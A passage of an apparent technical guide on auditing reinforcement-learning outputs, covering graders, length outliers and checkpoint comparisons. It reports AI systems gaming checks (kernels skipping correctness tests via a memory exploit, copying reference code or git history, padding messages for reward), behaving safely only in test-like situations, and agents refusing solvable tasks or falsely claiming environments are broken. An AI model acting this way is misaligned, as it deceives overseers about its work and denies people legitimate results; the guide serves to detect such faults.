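The lowest-reward outputs include real failures, good work that the grader rejected, and attempts at tasks the model had no fair chance of completing. A test may demand one exact output when several are valid. The program that extracts the final answer may miss it because the model wrote it in an unexpected format. An agent may lack a tool that the task requires, and the transcript then often contains an error such as "command not found". The model may also refuse. Each of these can receive the same zero reward as a wrong answer.

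In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues describe running agents on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents attempted each puzzle ten times, producing 400 transcripts, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right flag. The results were unexpectedly poor, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts by hand. In several, the agent declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". In others, it stopped making progress halfway through.

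They next tried to count the refusals by searching the agents' own messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but they read further and found that models refuse in varied language, sometimes clearly but without an obvious keyword. The researchers therefore defined four levels of refusal and had a language model sort the transcripts. When they checked its work, they found that some models had also given up early and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable or that the computing environment was broken. They added this behavior to their definition of an indirect refusal.

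The researchers used the low scores to choose which transcripts to read, and found that some low scores came from agents refusing puzzles they might still have been able to solve. But they could not tell from a handful of transcripts how common refusals were.

The damage such a fault does in training depends on how many attempts it affects. If a missing tool makes all 16 attempts at a task fail, every attempt's reward equals the group average, so the task contributes nothing to training. This wastes computing time but reinforces no bad habit. If the answer extractor instead rejects one correct attempt out of 16 while eight others pass, that attempt scores 0.5 below the group average, and training moves the model away from correct work. The second fault is worse and harder to notice because the task's pass rate looks normal.

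Reading the lowest-reward rollouts takes patience, since even in the invented run 48 of the 60 are ordinary failures. Dubois and her co-authors suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. This works well for low-reward rollouts because a crash, a refusal or a rejected final answer will often show in the last few messages.

### Extremes that exposed a faulty grader

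In February 2025, Sakana AI published results from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. The system scored each kernel by how much faster it ran than a standard version. It improved 186 of 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. But the company reported speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, and in its announcement it described gains of 10 to 100 times.

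Sakana AI had released the kernels along with the report, so outsiders could examine them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user looked at some of the kernels and noticed that the system had cheated by finding a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that third parties couldn't reproduce the claimed speedups and that the company acknowledged the exploit within days. Sakana AI's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, says that existing kernel benchmarks have "exploitable loopholes" and introduces a stricter benchmark.

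Nothing about the median of 1.52 suggested a problem. The suspicious figures were 30 times higher, and a person had to read the code behind them to find out why. This closely fits the heavy-tailed case, although nobody has published a count of how many of the fastest kernels were genuine.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI had used, explains how a program can get credit for doing nothing. The evaluation code first runs the standard version, which leaves the correct result in memory. An empty kernel that is then given the same memory for its output passes the check because the correct result is already there. The lab has also seen models write a kernel but never call it, and run the computation on one queue of the chip while the timer measures another. It warns that new exploits keep appearing after each repair and recommends "carefully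 inspecting any outputs that achieve high scores", even when all automatic checks pass.

The lab also shows how to decide when a score is too good. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data through memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, which is too short to raise that limit. A kernel that finishes in under 0.138 milliseconds cannot be doing the work. Few tasks have a limit this firm, but where one exists, reviewers can read every output that beats it.

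The same fault matters more in training, where the score shapes the model. *Kevin* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, and found that the model could earn reward by copying the standard version instead of writing its own. The researchers studied the model's failures and added strict rules to the grader to block such tricks.

Researchers can also apply the method directly to the grader. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

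In the two rankings that the paper presents in most detail, the highest-scoring words looked sensible. One model's top words included "love", "wonder", "hope" and the obscure coinage "sonder", and the other model ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring words revealed a fault that a benchmark score would not. They included ordinary names for groups of people, along with the expected slurs and words for violence, or fragments of computer code. One model gave "homosexuals" a lower score than "jihadists". The researchers think the models learned to penalize such words themselves because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples used for training.

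The top results were stranger in a second test, in which the ten models scored thousands of things, people and concepts drawn from Wikipedia. "Unconditional love" scored highest on five of the models, "Sports bra" on one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* on another. All ten were highly ranked reward models trained for much the same purpose.

Christian and colleagues could score every possible answer only because the answers were one token long, and a model in training would hardly ever write most of them. Their results therefore show what a grader would reward or punish, but don't establish that any model has learned the bias. By contrast, sorting real rollouts by reward can reveal only the errors that the model has already encountered.

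### When thousands of rollouts have the same reward

Many graders award only 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so reward can't identify a top 60 among the passes. Suppose 6,000 of the invented rollouts pass and 4,000 fail. All 30 cases of B are among the passes, and 60 random passes have a 26% chance of including one, compared with 17% for a random batch from the whole run. Sampling by outcome works better for C, which makes up 5% of the failures. A batch of 60 random failures has a 95% chance of including a case of C, compared with 70% for a random batch from the whole run.

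Outputs can also cluster near the top of a graded reward if it has a maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies how the shape of the reward distribution affects selection, considers rewards from 0 to 1. On this scale, a heavy tail means that many outputs score close to 1, and small differences in reward among them may mean little.

Other information can break the ties. Sometimes the grader computed a finer number before rounding, such as the share of tests passed or the running time. Otherwise, the results of other attempts at the same task can help. In a group of 16 attempts with one pass, that pass gets a push of 1 − 1/16, or +0.94. In a group with 15 passes, each gets only +0.06. Training therefore reinforces lone passes most strongly, and they are also the passes that most need explaining. A lone failure among 15 passes gets a push of −0.94 and is a good place to look for a grader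 that rejected correct work.

Reading a passing and a failing attempt at the same task together makes it easier to find why one passed and the other failed. Both started from the same prompt, so a reader can look for the point where they diverge. If the passing attempt edited the test file there, that explains why it passed. Tasks with mixed results provide these pairs, which is one reason to follow the advice of Dubois and her co-authors to sample tasks whose scores vary a lot between attempts.

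These comparisons stop working once an exploit has spread to every attempt. All 16 then pass, training reinforces none of them, and the task looks easy. Two other signs listed by Dubois and her co-authors can still help: a success that took suspiciously few steps, and a model that solves hard tasks while failing easier ones. The second requires an independent measure of difficulty.

### What sorting by reward leaves out

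Sorting outputs by reward helps find only faults that affect the reward. The verbal tic A is unrelated to reward, so it is as easy to overlook in the top 60 as in a random batch, and the harmful reply E never appears. Such faults can be urgent even if, as defenders of the rule can argue, training doesn't reinforce what the grader ignores. The tic became four times as common over ten checkpoints even though it didn't affect the reward, and a single harmful reply can matter a great deal even if such replies don't become more common.

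Some faults affect an output's reward, but too little to place it among the highest or lowest. An agent that fakes one step of a long task may earn a middling score. A habit may also raise the reward so slightly that outputs with it stay scattered across the whole range, even as thousands of small training updates make the habit more common.

An output that wrongly earned a high reward may also fool the reader. This is most likely when the grader is a reward model trained on people's preferences, since it may have learned their mistakes. Gao and his co-authors mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Someone watching its best-rated attempts would presumably have approved of them, as the raters did.

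The remedy is to give the reader evidence that the grader lacked, such as a reference solution, the hardware limit for a kernel or a second set of tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of agent records from three leading models, compares the score an agent could see and improve with its results on hidden tasks. When a second score like this exists, the outputs where the two scores differ most are better to read than those with the highest visible score.

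Reading only the extremes also can't show how common a fault is. Finding 18 exploits in 60 readings would suggest a prevalence of 30%, a hundred times the true figure, and a reader who sees only the best and worst work may misjudge the model in other ways too. This method can also miss endless repetition (D). If a model gives the right answer and then repeats itself until it hits the length limit, a grader that checks only the answer may award full marks, leaving the rollout among thousands of ordinary passes.

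## The case for reading outputs of unusual length or format

Sorting outputs by length finds endless repetition, which a grader of final answers can miss. In the invented run, half of the 100 longest rollouts have this fault (D), so the longest 60 should include about 30 cases, compared with an average of 0.3 in a random batch of 60.

A computer can check every output in a run within seconds for its length, the number of steps the agent took, the error messages its tools returned, the languages in the text and the layout of the answer. These checks don't depend on a grader, so they still work when the grader is faulty. For example, agents in the hacking exercises that AISI studied had instructions to call a tool on every turn, but a simple count showed that two agents did so less than half the time.

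The counts can also expose faults outside the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers in August and early September 2025, and that these complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems. A count of unexpected characters might have caught the fault that produced them sooner, though probably not the one that sent requests to the wrong servers.

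### Comparing attempts at the same prompt

The longest outputs in a run tend to come from the hardest tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 records of 19 coding agents working on the same 500 software bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, and *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had earlier found gaps of 12.6% to 82.5%. But the result reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task. The agents that solved it took 44.0 steps on average, and those that failed took 39.6. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which makes failures look long. (Each agent tried each task once, so the second comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may simply check their work more.)

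It is therefore better to compare each output with other attempts at the same prompt. The obvious measure is the number of standard deviations from the group's mean, but extreme outputs inflate the standard deviation and so hide one another. If two of 16 attempts run to the same token limit, neither can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, however high the limit is. A reader who opened only outputs beyond three standard deviations would miss both. The median is much harder to distort, which suggests the score

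score_i = (x_i − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x_i is the length of attempt i, m is the group's median length, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances |x_i − m|. The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when lengths follow a bell curve. If the median is 1,000 tokens and the MAD is 50, two attempts that run to 32,000 tokens would each score about 418.

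The score's denominator needs a minimum, because the MAD is zero when more than half of the attempts share a value, as often happens with counts of error messages. Small groups can also miss a fault. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B fell into repetition in two of ten attempts at one long task, but in none when the researchers sampled only three. Token use also ordinarily varies widely between attempts at the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 coding tasks four times each. The most expensive attempt at a task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and in some cases up to 30 times as many.

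Large negative scores deserve reading too. They can come from refusals, crashes, successes that took a shortcut, or agents that gave up early.

### What the signals tend to mean

| Signal | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output ends at the token limit | Endless repetition | A hard task or a low limit |
| The same tool call many times | A stuck agent or a broken tool | Rerunning tests after each edit |
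| Success in very few steps | A shortcut around the task | An easy task |
| Several languages in one output | Reasoning that people can't follow | A translation task or a quotation |
| Malformed answer | A serving fault or unclear instructions | A task that calls for an unusual layout |

The last page of an output that hit the token limit usually shows whether the model was looping or still making progress. If it was making progress, the problem may lie in the training setup. Training programs often give a bad reward to any output that hits the limit, which can punish sound reasoning merely for being long (*DAPO*, 2025). In the paper's experiments, leaving these outputs out of the update made training more stable and improved the results.

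Loops are common in some reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) at least 20 times. They tested a small model and the larger model whose answers it was trained on. When both always chose the most likely next token, the small model looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems and the larger one in 4%. The small model's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest, so even real loops cluster on hard tasks. Looping largely disappeared when the models chose tokens more randomly, but it still occurs in newer models. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), a system for turning descriptions into engineering designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until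 it reached its length limit in 8.5% to 10% of samples, while GPT-5 never did.

The measured rate of repetition depends heavily on the definition. *One Byte, One Token* reports that 46% of one model's answers contained a repeated eight-unit sequence, while a stricter criterion, which counted only loops and repeated whole sentences, gave 4% to 6%. The paper cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. Text matching can also miss a loop whose wording changes, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that repeat the same argument in different words. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained with a repetition check learned more complex forms of repetition that the check couldn't detect. Length is a useful second signal because such responses often run to the length limit, whatever their wording.

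Some training programs stop an output when the model starts repeating itself in a loop. A model in a loop assigns a very high probability to each next token, so *MiniMax-M1* (2025) stopped any output in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Such an output may have an ordinary length, so it helps to sort outputs by the reason they ended as well as by length.

Repeated actions are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files in their most expensive attempts. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then leveled off, which suggests that much of the extra work was wasted. In the Diplomacy runs, Yan and colleagues found an agent that sent duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each, and wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Sorting by reward would not directly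 reveal the duplicate diary entries. The researchers discovered them through a more elaborate analysis of the text and confirmed them with keyword matching, but counting duplicates would probably have been enough to flag them.

Mixing languages is a weaker sign of trouble than it first appeared. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rewards only for correct answers and a basic layout. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

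*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) identified the language of each line written by a range of reasoning models. The models mixed languages more on harder tasks, and most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. The mixing occurred mainly in the reasoning rather than the final answer. Forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their accuracy on logic puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which covers more than 80,000 reasoning records, associates accurate switching with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. A reader looking for faults should therefore start with the outputs that switch most densely and leave those with an occasional foreign phrase for later.

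### Grouping outputs by content

Some outputs are strange in content but ordinary in length and layout. To look for these, a reader can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reader can then cluster the outputs by these lists and read a few from each cluster. But agent records may cluster by the software the agent was working on instead of by what it did. To address this, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) has a language model summarize each action in two short lines, without task details, before computing the embedding.

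Tests on three collections of agent actions that contained known cheating suggest that opening the most isolated points first is slower than choosing at random. Choosing points as far as possible from those already opened, a reader would open an average of 11, 149 and 40 actions before reaching the first case of cheating. Random choice took 6, 91 and 29. Favoring crowded parts of the map took only 1, 62 and 4, though the results varied widely between repetitions.

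Small, dense clusters are a better place to start than isolated points, probably because a model that has found a trick uses it repeatedly and those cases cluster tightly, while most isolated points are one-off oddities. In the third collection, the telltale command appeared in only 79 of 4,006 actions, but those actions formed an easily visible cluster. However, the harmful reply E occurs only once, so it forms no cluster.

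Adding more signals doesn't solve the problem of ordinary-looking faults, because simple counts can't detect a fluent, false answer of average length. If a reader flags the most extreme 1% of outputs on each of 20 unrelated signals, about 18% of all outputs get a flag, or 1,800 in the invented run. That is too many to read, so the reader has to pick a few signals by guessing what will break. Reading the longest 60 rollouts is no better than random reading for finding A, B or C.

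### When a fault becomes the norm

As with rewards, comparing attempts at the same prompt stops working when most of them share the fault. If nine of 16 attempts loop until they hit the length limit, the median length is the limit, and the normal attempts look unusually short. Someone who reads both the shortest and longest attempts may still notice the problem, but if all 16 loop, none is an outlier.

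Training can make responses unusually short or long across a whole run. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a standard training method drove the average response length almost to zero. The paper's own method kept it stable, but without the length penalty the average rose sharply. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a model's responses grew much longer and more of them repeated themselves or hit the length limit, but someone watching only the task scores would have seen a modest improvement.

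Slow growth in length is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became steadily longer during training, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the model learning to think for longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains such growth differently. The training formula divides each attempt's push evenly among its tokens. With a push of −0.5, each token gets −0.0005 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00005 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and they contributed significantly to the growth in the paper's experiments. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the same division favors short responses when most answers are correct. Longer thinking and the formula could both have contributed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth. A reader can check by plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.

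Two other causes of longer outputs are easier to rule out. One is a change of settings. DeepSeek doubled the token limit late in the run, and both length and performance jumped. The other is a reward model that has learned to favor long answers. To guard against this, DeepSeek made the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the 66,000 pairs it used to train R1's helpfulness reward model.

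To find a fault that has become normal in a group of outputs, the reader needs to compare the group with outputs from outside it. These can come from an earlier checkpoint, from another model on the same tasks, or from the same model on different tasks. The full version of Hodoscope does this by measuring how crowded each part of the map is for one group, subtracting the average for the other groups, and directing the reader to where the difference is largest. In the three tests, reaching the first case of cheating took an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions.

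The first of those collections came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from software libraries. Zhong and colleagues compared models and found that MiniMax-M2.5 searched the files' saved history unusually often. The history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Comparing groups is less effective when they all have the same fault, and on Commit0 the scores of four other models also fell, by about 12 points each.

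## Reading around sudden changes in training

Before comparing a model with its earlier self, a reader has to choose which points in the training run to compare. One way is to look for sudden changes in the average reward, which engineers usually plot at every step anyway. If the reward stays around 0.40 for a long time and then climbs to 0.55 within a few steps, the model has probably begun to do something new around then. The reader can compare a few rollouts from before the jump with a few from after it. This works without a guess about what the new behavior looks like, as long as the behavior affects the reward. Sudden drops can be checked the same way.

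Abrupt shifts also occur in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and found that some suddenly switched strategy once they became capable enough. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, more capable agents kept cars waiting on the on-ramp so that highway traffic could move fast. But they mainly compared agents of different capability, not successive steps of one training run. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of reading around jumps against reading at random, so the case for reading around jumps rests on arithmetic and a few studies of how behaviors spread.

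### From the jump to its cause

A jump in average reward is worth investigating only if it is larger than the noise. If each step has 512 independent pass-or-fail rollouts, the average reward has a standard error of up to 0.022, and the difference between neighboring steps has a standard error of up to 0.031. A rise of less than about 0.06 from one step to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The actual noise is somewhat larger, because rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

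The next step is to split the rise by task, which also shows whether the mix of tasks has changed. If task type k makes up a share w_k of the rollouts before the jump and w'_k after it, with average rewards r_k and r'_k, then

change in average reward = sum over k of w_k × (r'_k − r_k) + sum over k of (w'_k − w_k) × r'_k

The first sum is the change in average reward from different results on the same kinds of tasks, and the second is the change from the new mix of tasks. For example, if a model passes 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 50% to 70% raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.65, even though the model hasn't changed.

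A change to the grader can also cause a jump. To check, one can run the current grader on rollouts saved from before the jump. If it scores them higher than they were scored originally, the grader accounts for at least part of the rise. Changed settings can cause a jump too, as happened when DeepSeek doubled its token limit.

Many rewards are sums of several parts, and it helps to plot each part separately. In the Diplomacy runs, Yan and colleagues gave the model 1 point for each supply center (a scoring territory) it gained and subtracted 1 for each it lost. The model also earned 0.2 points for each center above its starting number and 0.02 for each message it sent to another player during the movement phases. It lost 0.05 points for each message at other times and 0.1 for each malformed tool call. Fifty extra messages during the movement phases therefore added as much reward as the 1 point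 for gaining a center. A rise in the total reward could come from better play or from more messages, and plotting the parts separately shows which.

Reading outputs is necessary only at that point. Neighboring training steps usually contain different tasks, so the reader should run both checkpoints on the same tasks, choosing those where the reward rose most. A budget of 60 outputs covers 30 tasks, with one attempt per task from each checkpoint.

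A suspected cause should also account for the size of the jump. If an exploit adds 0.5 to the reward of each rollout that uses it, and the share of rollouts using it has risen by 10 percentage points, the exploit explains a rise of 0.05 in the average reward. If the average rose by 0.15, the exploit explains only a third of the jump.

### Why the jump comes late

The same multiplication shows how little a new exploit affects the average reward at first. In the invented run, exploit B appears in 0.3% of rollouts. If it earns 0.5 extra reward each time, it raises the average by 0.0015, far less than the noise. If it appeared in 30% of rollouts, it would raise the average by 0.15, which would be easy to notice.

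The more strongly training favors the exploit, the faster it rises from 0.3% to 30%. In a simple model, each step multiplies the probability of a rollout by exp(η × A), where A is its push and η is a constant that reflects the learning rate. Rollouts with the exploit have a push 0.5 higher than otherwise similar rollouts without it, so each step multiplies the odds of the exploit (its probability divided by the probability of its absence) by exp(0.5 × η). If that factor is 2, the odds take about seven steps to rise from 0.003 to 0.43, which corresponds to a probability of 30%.

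| Step | Rollouts with the exploit | Added to the average reward | Rise since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.0015 | |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 28% | 0.139 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.218 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.377 | 0.074 |

The rise from one step to the next first exceeds 0.06 between steps 7 and 8. By then, with 512 rollouts per step, the model has used the exploit more than 300 times. Grader errors tend to collect among the highest-reward rollouts, so someone reading those at step 2 or 3 could have found the exploit much earlier.

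The table also shows that the earlier sample should come from well before the visible rise, not just before the jump. Ten rollouts from step 7 would contain about three cases of the exploit and ten from step 8 about four, and no reader could tell that difference from chance. Ten rollouts from step 0 would most likely contain none. The drawback of going back further is that more of the model's other behavior will have changed in between.

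Real training is less regular. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a step of 512 rollouts has about a 21% chance of containing no case of the exploit, in which case training can't reinforce it directly. Growth can also be much slower. If the odds grow by 10% per step instead of doubling, the same climb takes 52 steps, and no single step adds more than about 0.012 to the average reward. The plot then shows a gentle slope, with no jump to read around.

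### Traits that spread without earning a reward

A behavior can become more common even if the grader never rewards it, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that training favors for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait from one generation to the next. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. If the score of a given output never changes, the average level of the trait changes by

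ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more probable. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, with prevalence p, the equation reduces to

Δp = p × (1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it)

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.003 at a prevalence of 0.3% and 0.25 at 50%, which is why the exploit in the table spreads slowly at first and fastest in the middle. The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues made the reward depend only on an answer's quality and gave some answers a separate trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

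They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included an answer suggested by another person, and the model earned reward only for being correct. To measure the suggestions' influence, they gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answer changed to match. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, their influence ended near zero.

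Following the suggestion arguably helped the model earn reward in this experiment, and wasn't just a side effect of training. With four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time and the suggestion was right half the time, so a model that was weak at arithmetic could earn reward by copying it. The result is still a useful warning about jumps, because a rise in reward from copying could look like better arithmetic. A reader who saw only questions with correct suggestions would have trouble telling the two apart. Changing the suggestion while keeping the question the same would distinguish them.

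The Price equation accounts for changes that have already happened, and Soubki and colleagues say it can't forecast a training run without further assumptions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further in identifying causes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups.

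An earlier mathematical sketch, *Physics of RL*, illustrates why such pressures may be hard to see in a plot of reward. In it, a model can earn reward either through skills specific to each task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. If the second approach has an initial advantage and carries over well between tasks, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to dominate. The sketch depends on strong assumptions, including that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other. But if it is roughly right, plotting reward separately for each task may show only a small rise on many of them, which wouldn't make it obvious which outputs to read first.

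### What happened in the Diplomacy runs

The Diplomacy study is the most detailed public example of tracing such changes through a training run. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, in two runs, one of which kept improving while the other stalled. Each training step used eight groups of 16 games, and the two runs cost about $30,000 in total.

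The researchers used two methods to generate hypotheses about how the model's behavior changed. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or style. The researchers passed the game records through a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for features that became more or less active during training. A language model described these features and grouped similar ones into "meta-features". In the second method, one language model summarized each selected game in about 10,000 tokens and combined the summaries for each step. Another language model read the combined summaries and proposed hypotheses.

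The summaries mostly showed broad patterns, such as alliances against Germany and fewer errors with tools, while the features showed details of wording, including ultimatums and a habit of posing as Napoleon. References to empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, although no part of the reward concerned tone.

Comparing the two runs supports the arithmetic about late jumps. Their rewards were similar until step 9, when the successful run pulled ahead. But one feature had already diverged at step 6, and when the researchers read the text that activated it, they found that it tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use this tool. A reader who compared steps 8 and 9 could have missed the change because it began at step 6. Soubki and colleagues saw a similar order in a small model learning school mathematics. Features correlated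 with reward at the start leveled off after three to five of the 20 steps, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

The three-step lead is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of runs that the researchers examined afterward, knowing which had failed. Someone watching the successful run at step 6 would have seen one changing feature among thousands. A plain count of calls to each tool would probably have shown the same divergence, without a sparse autoencoder.

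The duplicate messages and diary entries are an example of unrewarded behavior spreading. Only the messages earned points, but the features for the two habits rose together. Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. That is plausible, but the diary habit could also have spread because it happened to occur in games that went well. Either way, plotting the message reward separately could have exposed the message habit, but no part of the reward would have exposed the diary habit.

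Yan and colleagues also tested whether their hypotheses were useful. Three developers of the game environment rated 90% of the summary-based hypotheses as helpful, against 85% of the meta-features and 63% of the single features. In another test, language models had to decide which of two 250-token passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Only 21% of the summary-based hypotheses significantly improved their accuracy, compared with 45% of single features and 90% of meta-features. The short passages put the summaries at a disadvantage, because a long betrayal takes more than 250 tokens to play out. Even so, the developers' ratings were a poor predictor of which hypotheses would help with this task.

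Human readers did worse in a second study, in which 32 people made the same kind of judgment, first without help and then with a description of one change. Without help they were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. A description of the model's growing tendency to divide the map into "my territory" and "yours" raised accuracy to 100%, while one about the model having less trouble with its tools lowered it to zero. Eight of the 18 descriptions raised accuracy and ten lowered it, and the average effect was less than one percentage point.

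These figures are very imprecise because each person saw only five pairs with a description, so each description got at most nine answers on average. The study still gives reason for caution when reading around a jump. Even when one passage came from the first five steps and the other from the last five, people couldn't tell them apart unaided, and a true statement about the run could mislead them if the passages didn't show the behavior. Whole outputs for the same task should be easier to compare, but the study didn't test that.

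The researchers tested whether the new behaviors improved play by describing ten of them in the instructions to an untrained copy of the model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The reported significance test (p = 0.006) appears to assume 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten games, which would put the result just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The experiment also added all ten behaviors at once, so it can't show which ones helped and which merely spread alongside them.

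### Skills, formats and changes without a jump

A jump may reflect a newly spreading exploit, a fault in the environment that the model has learned to use or avoid, or a real skill such as ending a phase correctly. It may also reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics and graded each answer in two ways. The strict grade required a correct answer inside the prescribed markers, while the lenient grade ignored the markers. During a short run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers with the markers rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Much of the apparent progress came from the model using the markers more often, since the lenient score changed much less.

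Real improvement came more slowly. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model's internal features changed smoothly, with about 86% of the total increase in the first 50 steps. They also examined 29 problems that a related model had failed before training and solved afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved every one at least once. A skill that seems new may therefore be an old one that has become more common, and the reader may find successful examples both before and after a jump.

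Other changes, such as the verbal tic (A) and the harmful reply (E), never produce a jump. Real progress can also mask a fault. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments where models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common. Slow drift across checkpoints also produces no jump in the plot, so a reader who waits for one may never open the outputs that show the drift.

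## Comparing outputs from two checkpoints

A reader can catch slow drift by comparing two checkpoints' replies to the same prompts. In the invented run, the verbal tic is easier to notice next to an earlier checkpoint's reply, which lacks it. The comparison doesn't need a grader, so it still works when the reward is wrong or unrelated to the behavior.

Reading outputs in pairs also helps reveal omissions, which are hard to notice in a single output. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks, one at a time, and compared each trained version with the original. One test task asked the model to send statements to clients who owed money, following the company's standard policy. The original model read the invoices, wrote that it had all the data it needed, and sent two statements. The trained version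 opened the inbox first, found a message that set a minimum balance, and sent only one. Someone who read only the original model's output could easily miss that it never opened the inbox.

### Making the pairs comparable

The two checkpoints should get the same prompts, instructions, tools, length limit and sampling settings, including temperature (how randomly the model picks its words). Otherwise a change in the setup can look like a change in the model. Even then, the result may hold only for those settings. Mehta and Chen's coding version beat the original by 8.6 percentage points on held-out tasks at the medium reasoning effort used in training, but by only 2.4 points at full effort.

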